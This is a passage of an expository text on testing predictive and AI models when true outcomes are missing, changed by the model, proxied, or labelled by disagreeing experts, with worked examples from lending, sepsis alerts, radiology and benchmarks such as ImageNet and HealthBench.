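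Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which needs no new experiment if courts already assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 70 of 100. The tester takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 whom the model rates as most risky, and counts how many of the other 70 failed to return to court. All 70 outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released these defendants, so the tester can compare them with the outcomes of the stricter judge's 70.

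A tester can also have the model advise people who make the final decisions. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly selects which cases come with the model's advice. Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants without advice, and 570 repay. With advice, they approve 650 of another 1,000, and 618 repay. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but randomisation makes the total number who would repay about the same in both groups. The advice therefore led to about 48 more loans to people who repaid and 2 more to people who defaulted, whatever that number is. This assumes that a borrower's behaviour depends only on whether the loan was granted, not on who or what made the decision.

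#### Evidence from a real lender

Monedo, the lender in the Spanish study, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved normally. Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to check several ways of estimating a model's performance. Testing only on normally approved loans gave an AUROC estimate that was off by about 0.12. Giving extra weight to the approved loans most typical of all applicants did no better, with an error of 0.13. They got the smallest error, 0.01, by repeatedly drawing random provisional labels for refused applicants according to their estimated risk and averaging the results.

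However, the range calculation shows that the random sample cannot have come from the same mix of applicants as Monedo's other applications, although Kozodoi and colleagues describe it as representing everyone who applied. Monedo accepted 39,579 of those other applications and refused 18,047. Even if every refused applicant had gone bad, the rate for the two groups together would have been 58%, and the sample's 66% is too far above this to be chance. Selection therefore explains only part of the gap between 39% and 66%.

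A wide range doesn't always prevent a decision. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) provide a test of whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm can be one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, whatever the missing answers are. If it cannot, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing answers are. The result is mathematical and holds only for particular measures of accuracy and fairness. Software and real applications are still in preparation.

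### Outcomes that the system changes

Suppose doctors give antibiotics whenever a sepsis model raises an alarm. The model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have developed sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent 45 of those cases. The records then show sepsis in only 15 of the 100, so a tester who relies on the records will count 85 false alarms when there were really 40. Each prevented case is counted as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when the treatment is more effective.

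Researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. The idea is older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought reliable economic forecasts were impossible because any authoritative forecast would change people's behaviour. Later scholars showed that a forecast can, in principle, match the outcome it causes.

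*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecast that achieves this may still be useless. For example, if an app predicts which of two roads will be jammed and drivers avoid that road, the other one fills up. If the app instead gives each road a 50% chance every day, it may be right on average, but drivers can't use the forecast to choose a road.

Predictions can also make themselves come true. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,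 so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped. With invented numbers:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUROC improves because the difference between the two groups has grown, so a monitoring team that looked only at AUROC would report a success.

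Calibration does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, among patients given a 70% chance of survival, 70% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has not improved anyone's treatment. Either doctors treat each group as they did before, or the treatment they changed makes no difference to that group. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. But one realistic counterexample is enough to show that a good score after release does not prove benefit.

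Retraining on the new records can entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that rules out patients for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Some patients who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that threshold. Without ECMO, more of them may die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records will not show the improvement, because none of them receive the treatment.

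*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. To do this, a hospital has to record who saw each prediction and what they did next. Running the model silently for a while, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model, stops its alarms from affecting outcomes. But the patients still receive ordinary care, so the test shows what happens under the current treatment policy, not what would happen without treatment.

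Neither approach shows whether using the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or wards have access to the model and compare how all their patients fare. Comparing a hospital before and after the model's introduction is weaker evidence, because other things change over the same period.

### Proxy labels

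A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's future care as a proxy for how ill the patient was.

Unequal access to care means less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to the summary of the study in Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score where the algorithm began to select patients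 automatically.

Patients with the same score went on to have similar costs regardless of race. A tester who checked the algorithm against recorded costs, even separately for each group, would have passed it. The researchers found the fault only because they had a second measure, the number of chronic illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

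More data on costs would not have revealed the problem. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the label with other proxies, or examining some of the records more closely. In practice, a tester can:

1. Write down the quantity that matters and the quantity on record.
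2. List everything else that affects the record, such as access to doctors, insurance or the number of police patrols.
3. Find a second measure with different weaknesses, such as blood test results instead of costs.
4. Compare groups on the second measure among people with the same score.
5. If the groups differ, have experts review the full files of a random sample.

The list in step 2 is easier to write if the dataset has good documentation. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus document, recommends that dataset creators state who chose the labels and how they produced them, and that they flag proxies such as cost.

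A proxy can also mislead developers about which inputs to use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that extra data can make a risk score worse, contrary to a common view. Suppose a court wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a defendant's address will help to predict arrest even where it has little to do with crime. Adding the address would improve the model's results when tested against arrest records, but could make its predictions of crime worse.

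Recent work has made the choice of label part of the test. Dutta and colleagues (2026), for example, compared three definitions of sepsis, which are competing proxies for the same illness. Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a patient's chronic illnesses and cost of care as separate outcomes. In their health example, an algorithm makes an error if it enrols a healthy person or leaves out a very sick one, regardless of what their care costs.

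### Experts who disagree

Many labels are expert opinions. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers, mostly practising radiologists, in the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they decided whether to adopt five AI tools. All five had good published scores but disappointed the managers in trials at the hospital. The scores below are AUROCs, except those for the brain tumour tool, which measure how well its outlines overlap with an expert's.

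| Tool | Published score | What the managers found |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.99 | Doctors use different reference atlases and methods |
| Breast cancer from mammograms | 0.93 | Readers in the study had not seen patients' earlier images |
| Breast cancer from ultrasound | 0.88 | The tool used two cropped images and ignored important clinical details |
| Urgent cases from chest X-rays | 0.85–0.97 | The labels counted an enlarged heart as abnormal, which did not suit the hospital's purpose |
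| Outlines of brain tumours | 0.79–0.91 | Several accepted standards give different outlines |

The mammogram tool's developers had withheld earlier images so that people and software would work from the same information. But radiologists always compare a scan with earlier ones, and consider it malpractice not to. Lebovitz and colleagues present this as a flaw in the labels, although they also list biopsy results as the tool's reference standard. Withholding the images may therefore have handicapped the radiologists more than it damaged the labels. In either case, the tool's reported lead of 0.11 was over radiologists who were not working as they normally do.

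The hospital's own trials had a similar weakness. For most breast cases the reference was a single radiologist's opinion, so a disagreement could mean that either the radiologist or the tool was wrong, and the managers found cases of both. The disappointing results are good evidence that the tools did not match their published scores at this hospital, but weaker evidence of how often the tools were wrong. The tools also date from 2019, so their scores are little guide to how current models perform.

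The managers left the future of the two breast cancer tools open. They eventually proceeded with the bone age, brain tumour and chest X-ray tools, although they had not established that these three were accurate. They decided they could tolerate false alarms from the chest X-ray tool because it would only change the order in which doctors read the images, and doctors would still read every one. They thought their existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it.

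Before choosing a method, a tester has to find out whether the experts disagree about a fact or a definition. A biopsy can usually settle whether a lump is cancerous, so radiologists who disagree about a mammogram are making different guesses about the same fact. The tester can look for better evidence, but doctors mainly biopsy suspicious lumps, so the labels are selective. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover whether a patient the tool cleared had cancer after all.

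For the edge of a brain tumour or the age of a bone, further tests offer little help. A simple experiment can show what kind of disagreement it is:

1. Have two experts label the same 50 cases separately.
2. Ask each of them to label the cases again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers.
3. Give both experts the full patient file and the same written definition, and have them label the cases once more.

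If the experts now agree, their earlier disagreement came from missing information or vague instructions, and the tester can correct both. An expert who contradicts their own earlier answers is probably close to guessing on those cases. If each expert is consistent but the experts still disagree, they may be applying different standards. The tester should then report the system's score against each standard separately, or ask whoever will use the system to choose one. Combining several experts' opinions can average out individual mistakes, but it cannot show which standard is right.

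### Answers that nobody can check

Some questions have a right answer that nobody can confirm. Suppose a model reports that a large program contains no security flaws. Even years of searching without finding a flaw would not prove the report right, although a single flaw would disprove it. A tester can recognise such questions by asking what evidence would confirm an answer, who could produce it, and how much time and money that would take. If nobody could realistically produce the evidence, the tester has to check for properties that any right answer must have, such as giving the same verdict on two versions of the program that differ only in their variable names.

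In the playbook that accompanies its framework, NIST asks organisations to document any risks they will not measure and to justify not measuring them. The lender might record that the default rate among refused applicants is unknown and that, without further assumptions, the rate among all applicants can only be placed between 3% and 43%. It might also give the date by which the first randomly approved loans will have been running for a year.

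## Building a reference from fallible experts and allowing for its errors

When expert opinion is the best reference available, the tester has to decide how many experts to ask, what to show them and how to combine their answers. The experts will still make mistakes, so the tester also needs to estimate how often they are wrong and how their errors affect the system's score.

### Collecting the judgements

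With only one expert, the tester cannot detect the expert's mistakes. If two experts disagree, the tester knows the case is disputed but has no majority to settle it. An odd number of experts always produces a majority on a yes-or-no question. Suppose each expert is right on 80% of cases and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake on a case does not make another's more likely.

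| Experts per case | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 7 | 97% |

Asking two experts about every case, and three more only where the first two disagree, is more accurate than asking three experts about every case and costs about the same. The first two disagree on 32% of cases, so this takes 2.96 opinions per case on average, and the result is right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for three opinions on every case. These figures hold only if the experts' errors are independent. If every radiologist would misread the same 10% of X-rays, no panel of any size could be right more than 90% of the time.

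Each expert should work alone, without seeing the system's output, the other experts' answers or any earlier label. An expert who sees the system's answer first may drift towards it, which would raise the system's score without the system being any more accurate. Experts should still see everything they would normally use, such as a patient's earlier scans.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Another is adjudication, in which a senior expert or a meeting settles the disputed cases. Adjudication can correct slips, such as a shadow that one reader overlooked, but the adjudicator can be wrong too. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an adjudicator's label is just one more opinion. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, the result is a two-to-one vote that a different third doctor might have reversed.

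The tester can also keep the votes as they are and record, for example, that six out of ten experts saw pneumonia. Every individual answer is worth storing either way, because nobody can recover the votes from a combined label.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement makes experts look more reliable than they are, because people often agree by chance. If two radiologists each call one X-ray in ten abnormal, purely at random, they will agree on 82% of them (1% where both say abnormal and 81% where both say normal). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

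kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose the two radiologists agree on 90% of images. If each calls half the images abnormal, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. If each calls a tenth of them abnormal, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A report should therefore give the raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each case.

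In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists labeled 204 images of skin lesions. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.91 on whether a lesion was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The paper uses a common scale that rates a kappa above 0.8 as almost perfect. The dermatologists agreed much less about some of the visual features that support this diagnosis, including a "spoke-wheel" pattern. That pattern appeared in only about a dozen images, which may partly explain its low kappa.

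A high kappa does not prove that the experts are right. All four doctors had diagnosed this cancer in 91 lesions that were also biopsied. The biopsies confirmed 88 of these diagnoses, so the doctors had agreed on three that were wrong. None of the lesions they had cleared were biopsied, so the study cannot show how many cancers they missed.

### Estimating each expert's error rates

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's reliability from the votes alone. Their original problem, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), was to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. For a yes-or-no question, the method works like this:

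1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Compare each expert with the provisional answers to estimate that expert's sensitivity and specificity, and estimate the prevalence.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each case is truly positive.
4. Estimate the error rates and prevalence again from these probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

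Suppose that after step 2 the prevalence of pneumonia is 20%. Dr A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, while Drs B and C each have 70% and 80%. On one X-ray, Dr A sees pneumonia and the other two do not. Step 3 compares two products:

patient ill: 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0171

patient healthy: 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0102

The probability of pneumonia is 0.0171 ÷ (0.0171 + 0.0102), or 63%, although two of the three doctors voted against it. In step 4, this X-ray counts as 0.63 of an ill patient, whom Drs B and C missed, and 0.37 of a healthy patient, for whom Dr A raised a false alarm. The final numbers can depend on the starting point, so it is sensible to run the procedure from several.

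*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which uses the method with AI models as raters, recommends it when raters have different patterns of error. Otherwise there may be little to gain. In the dermatology study, the method and a majority vote gave the same labels for 200 of the 204 images. Having several doctors mattered more than how the researchers combined their labels, since pairs of doctors agreed on all the features in an average of only 128 images. Silva-Clavería and colleagues also trained one AI tool on a single doctor's labels and an identical one on the combined labels. The two tools found the same features in only 55.5% of the test images.

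#### What happens when experts make the same mistakes

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls conditional independence the method's key assumption. This means that once the true answer is known, one expert's verdict gives no further information about another's. Suppose Dr C copies Dr B. The two never disagree, and the calculation can fit their agreement perfectly by treating both as infallible. It then counts every disagreement as an error by Dr A, the only independent expert.

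Experts who never meet can also make the same mistakes, because some cases mislead everybody. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) gave six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 skin images that a set of AI models had all misclassified, mixed with 80 that the models had all classified correctly. The doctors' agreement with the dataset's labels had a kappa of 0.61 on the images the models got right, but only 0.08, barely better than chance, on the others. Wrong labels might explain some of that fall, but the doctors' agreement with each other, which does not depend on the labels, also dropped, from 0.46 to 0.28. Poor image quality was one cause.

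An extension called GLAD allows for difficulty by giving each expert an ability, α, and each case an easiness, β. The probability of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αβ)). An expert with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an easiness of 1, and 60% of the time on a case with an easiness of 0.2. GLAD handles cases where everyone is close to guessing, but not a case that leads most experts confidently to the same wrong answer, because their agreement makes the case look easy.

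### How a faulty reference distorts a score

Suppose a condition has a prevalence of 10%, and the model under test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The tester judges it against a panel with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If the model and the panel make independent mistakes, 10,000 patients would divide like this:

| | Panel finds illness | Panel finds no illness |
|---|---|---|
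| Truly ill | 800 (760 alarms) | 200 (190 alarms) |
| Truly healthy | 180 (9 alarms) | 8,820 (441 alarms) |
| Total | 980 (769 alarms) | 9,020 (631 alarms) |

The tester sees only the bottom row. The model's apparent sensitivity is 769 ÷ 980, or 78.5%, and its apparent specificity is 8,389 ÷ 9,020, or 93.0%. The apparent sensitivity is too low mainly because the panel labelled 180 healthy patients as ill. The model correctly clears 171 of them, but each counts as a missed case.

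Suppose a second model has learned to copy the panel exactly. It scores 100% on both measures while missing 200 of the 1,000 ill patients. The first model misses only 50 but scores far lower, so a tester who relied on these scores would choose the worse model.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for both the distortion and its correction. If the tester knows the panel's error rates, the first step is to recover the true prevalence:

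true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + panel specificity − 1) ÷ (panel sensitivity + panel specificity − 1)

Here this is (0.098 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.78, or 10%. Let a be the share of all patients with both an alarm and a panel finding of illness (0.0769), and b the share with an alarm only (0.0631). Sherwin's correction for sensitivity is then equivalent to:

true sensitivity = (a × panel specificity − b × (1 − panel specificity)) ÷ (true prevalence × (panel sensitivity + panel specificity − 1))

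This gives 0.0741 ÷ 0.078, or 95%, as it should. The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. In Sherwin's example of 110 patients, a test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference instead has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected sensitivity is 85%. The corrected specificity is reported as 100%, though the formula gives 101.5%. An impossible result like this can arise by chance in a small sample, or because the assumed error rates are wrong or the errors are not independent.

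When the new test and the reference tend to make the same errors, the new test can instead look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the new test catches 80% of cases, while the reference catches half of them and never gives a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients, it rises to 96%, because the reference then catches mainly the cases that are easy for both tests. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, describes the same pattern more generally, with independent errors commonly making a classifier look worse than it is and strongly correlated errors making it look better.

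The tester therefore has to check what data the system was trained on. A model trained on radiologists' readings and tested against more of them probably shares some of the radiologists' errors. A different kind of reference, such as a biopsy or a laboratory culture, is more likely to have errors that are independent of the model's.

### Estimating errors without a perfect reference

Usually nobody knows the panel's error rates, because measuring them would require a better reference. In 1980 S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that a tester can sometimes estimate the errors of two imperfect tests together, without treating either as the truth. Their method is a latent class model, in which each patient's true condition is a hidden, or latent, quantity.

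The tester applies both tests to everyone in two populations with different prevalences. There are six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. Each population has four possible combinations of results. Their shares must add up to 100%, so only three of the four are independent, which makes six observed frequencies for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for the share of animals that test positive twice. For prevalence p:

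share positive on both = (sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2 × p) + ((1 − specificity 1) × (1 − specificity 2) × (1 − p))

The other three combinations have similar equations. Suppose that an X-ray model and a radiologist each read 20,000 images from a city hospital and 20,000 from a group of rural clinics, with these invented results:

| | Hospital | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Both find pneumonia | 4,390 | 815 |
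| Only the model does | 2,410 | 1,985 |
| Only the radiologist does | 1,110 | 935 |
| Neither does | 12,090 | 16,265 |

One sensible set of values reproduces all these counts. Prevalence is 30% at the hospital and 5% at the clinics, the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. A second solution swaps ill and healthy patients, but it requires both the model and the radiologist to be worse than chance.

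The Dawid–Skene method is based on the same idea. Three experts rating a single population give seven independent frequencies, enough to estimate their six error rates and the prevalence. With only two experts and a single population, there are three frequencies for five unknowns, so the unknowns can't all be determined however much data the experts provide.

#### When the conditions fail

*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists three conditions for the Hui–Walter method. The first is that prevalence must differ between the populations, because otherwise the second population only repeats what the first one showed. Even when prevalence differs, the method may need a great deal of data. For one planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that 50,000 samples would be enough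 to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

Each test must also have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, which is a strong assumption for AI. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, had much higher specificity in Cleveland than at Michigan.

The last condition is that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose two tests are each wrong on 20% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of cases. If both are instead wrong on 11%, they will disagree on 18% of cases, exactly as often as two independent tests that are each right 90% of the time. The calculation will therefore put the accuracy of both tests at 90%, when it is really 80%. The fit will be perfect in every population, so adding more patients or more populations would not reveal the mistake.

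Tests may make errors on the same cases because they measure the same substance in the blood, or because mild cases are hard for every test, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. The tester can add terms to the model that allow for this. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did so for two antibody tests that measured the same biological process. But every extra term adds an unknown, so the tester needs another test or an outside assumption. Researchers are still studying which terms to include when the pattern of dependence is unknown. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) examines one approach on simulated data.

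A flawed latent class model may still be the better choice. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence biased the results but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

### A study whose result changed with the reference

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested whether AI advice helps untrained people label medical images. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, each student gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and could then change their own. The researchers chose the images so that the assistant would be right on only 35 of the 50, which gave students a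 reason to question it.

The images came from a public collection with labels on a five-grade scale. Grade 0 means no osteoarthritis, grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 mean it is present. 25 images were labelled grade 0 and 25 were labelled grade 2 or higher. Early results made the researchers doubt these labels, so they asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images again. The three worked separately, without seeing the old labels, the AI's answers or the students' answers, and then met to settle their disagreements.

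The new panel judged 23 of the 50 images to be grade 1, and so indeterminate. Of these, 14 were old negatives and 9 were old positives. The panel also judged 5 old negatives to be positive, and no old positives to be negative. Of the 27 clear images left, 21 were positive.

| Reference | Images scored | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
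| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

AI help had a statistically significant benefit (p < 0.05) against the old labels but not against the new ones. The higher scores in the second row mean little, because a student who answered "osteoarthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.

The contrast is weaker than it first looks. A secondary test on the 27 images found a significant benefit (p = 0.037). The old labels also gave a non-significant result on those 27 images (p = 0.087), so dropping the 23 doubtful images mattered more than relabelling the others. A fairer test of the relabelling keeps all 50 images. When Baltay and colleagues did this, they found no significant benefit whether they counted the doubtful images as negative (p = 0.841) or positive (p = 0.271).

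The assistant's apparent benefit was concentrated in the doubtful images. When students were scored against the old labels, seeing the assistant's answer raised their accuracy by 7.7 points on those 23 images and by 2.5 points on the other 27. The assistant had learned from labels in the same collection, so it steered students towards that collection's answers on the images that the panel could not classify. The new labels also changed other conclusions. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the old labels, but the relationship reversed and was no longer significant with the new ones.

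Baltay and colleagues caution that their study does not show which set of labels is closer to the truth. Before the panel met, its members' kappa was only 0.181 on the five-grade scale and 0.381 on the yes-or-no question. They gave higher grades on average than the old labels, so they may simply have been stricter. In their meeting, they sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of individual grades. The study therefore supports the limited conclusion that the measured benefit of AI depended on which experts supplied the reference. Anyone who has two plausible references should score the system against both and check how much of any difference comes from leaving cases out.

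### Wrong labels in benchmarks

Most testers use public benchmarks without relabelling them. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, is unusual because two projects have had people recheck all 50,000 of its validation images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the labels are wrong according to the more thorough check and 15.7% according to the other. The two checks agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so they are fallible too.

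Wrong labels accumulate in benchmarks that developers make hard by keeping only the images that existing models get wrong, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images where all of them disagreed with the label. Of those with a clear verdict from the more thorough check, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard image a benchmark builder would want.

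ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built in this way, and for 32% of the images it takes from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is correct. ImageNet-A, another hard benchmark, has wrong labels on about 10% of its images, which is no worse than ImageNet itself. It may have fewer errors than ImageNet-Hard because its builders had people pick out clear images of single objects from those the models had failed on.

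Guo then rescored models on ImageNet-Hard, showing why a tester should not correct only the labels that a model disputes. Adding the correct answers but keeping the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only objects that people had found in the picture, and leaving out pictures with no valid answer, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. In this second rescoring, the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had matched a wrong label. A tester who reviews only the model's apparent errors will never find these false successes, so the corrected score can only go up. It is safer to recheck a random sample of all the cases, or all of them if the test is small. The corrections changed rankings less than the number of wrong labels might suggest, moving models in the top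 ten by no more than two places.

### Where experts disagree and what it does to scores

In each case in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for medical chatbots, physicians decide whether a chatbot's reply meets one written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. Even with written criteria, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

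Most of the variation in the physicians' decisions, 81.8%, was specific to the case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The disagreement therefore didn't come from a few careless or unusually strict physicians, and weighting physicians by their overall strictness would achieve very little here.

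Missing information made a clear difference. Other physicians had marked which conversations lacked important context or were badly worded, and which involved real medical uncertainty.

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Doctors apparently have little trouble agreeing that a reply handles real uncertainty well. They disagree more when each has to guess what the patient left out, so it makes sense to fix the test cases before paying for more opinions. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause. Some of it may come from individual doctors being inconsistent, but no doctor graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how much. In a separate study that Borgohain and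 Mariathas cite, pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Because 94% of the HealthBench cases had just two graders, most disagreements were ties.

Disagreement among experts also limits what a test can reveal about a system. Elangovan and colleagues reason that if three out of five experts give the majority answer, another expert has about a 60% chance of giving it too. A skilled doctor would then score about 60% on such cases, little better than a coin toss. They checked this by comparing three radiologists' labels with those of a panel of five others on 500 chest X-rays. Across nine kinds of finding, the three averaged 63% accuracy where the panel had split three to two, and 95% where it was unanimous.

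This can hide a weak model. Gemini 3, a Google model that newer ones have overtaken, looked for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers in the same X-rays. On the 50 images where the panel split three to two, it scored 62% and the radiologists scored 67%. On the 345 images where the panel was unanimous, it scored 72% and the radiologists scored 98%. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. The tester should also report the number of cases at each level, since a unanimous group may contain very few positive cases.

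A tester can instead include the experts' disagreement in the score. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) uses a "soft" version of the AUROC, in which an image with six positive votes out of ten counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. Suppose three images received ten, six and no positive votes out of ten. One model ranks them in that order, and another swaps the first two. Under a majority vote, the first two images both count as positive, so both models get a perfect AUROC of 1. On the soft version, the first model gets 0.89, the best possible score for these images, and the second gets 0.71.

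On skin images and chest X-rays, switching to soft scores often changed the order of the models and sometimes changed which one ranked first. The soft rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the experts' labels. When models perform similarly, their ranking may therefore depend on how the experts' votes are combined. A changed ranking does not show which model would do more good in a clinic, and Lionetti and colleagues acknowledge that this remains to be tested.

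### Whether disagreement is noise or information

The choice between one combined label and the full set of votes reflects an older dispute. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, treats unwanted variation in professional judgement as error. A patient's diagnosis should not depend on which doctor is on duty. If doctors contradict even themselves, keeping every vote preserves many mistakes, and the test can reward a model for reproducing them. Dawid and Skene's method fits this view because it assumes each case has one correct answer and tries to recover it.

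Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, however, argue that annotators also disagree because the material is ambiguous, the instructions are vague or people really do see things differently. A single label then hides something true about the case. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) call disagreement "not noise to suppress, but signal to model". They point out that when a label depends on a single vote, removing one annotator can flip it and change the ranking of the systems under test. Their method gives partial credit instead, so a reply with a 63% probability of being correct gets 0.63 of a point. In their experiments, this produced more stable rankings than majority voting.

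A stable ranking can still be inaccurate, however, because a faulty reference can produce the same wrong ranking every time. Despite its slogan, STABLEVAL still assumes that each case has one correct level of quality, which the annotators report with varying reliability. It is mathematically close to Dawid and Skene's method and depends on the same assumption about independent errors. In practice, it differs by keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them to a yes or no.

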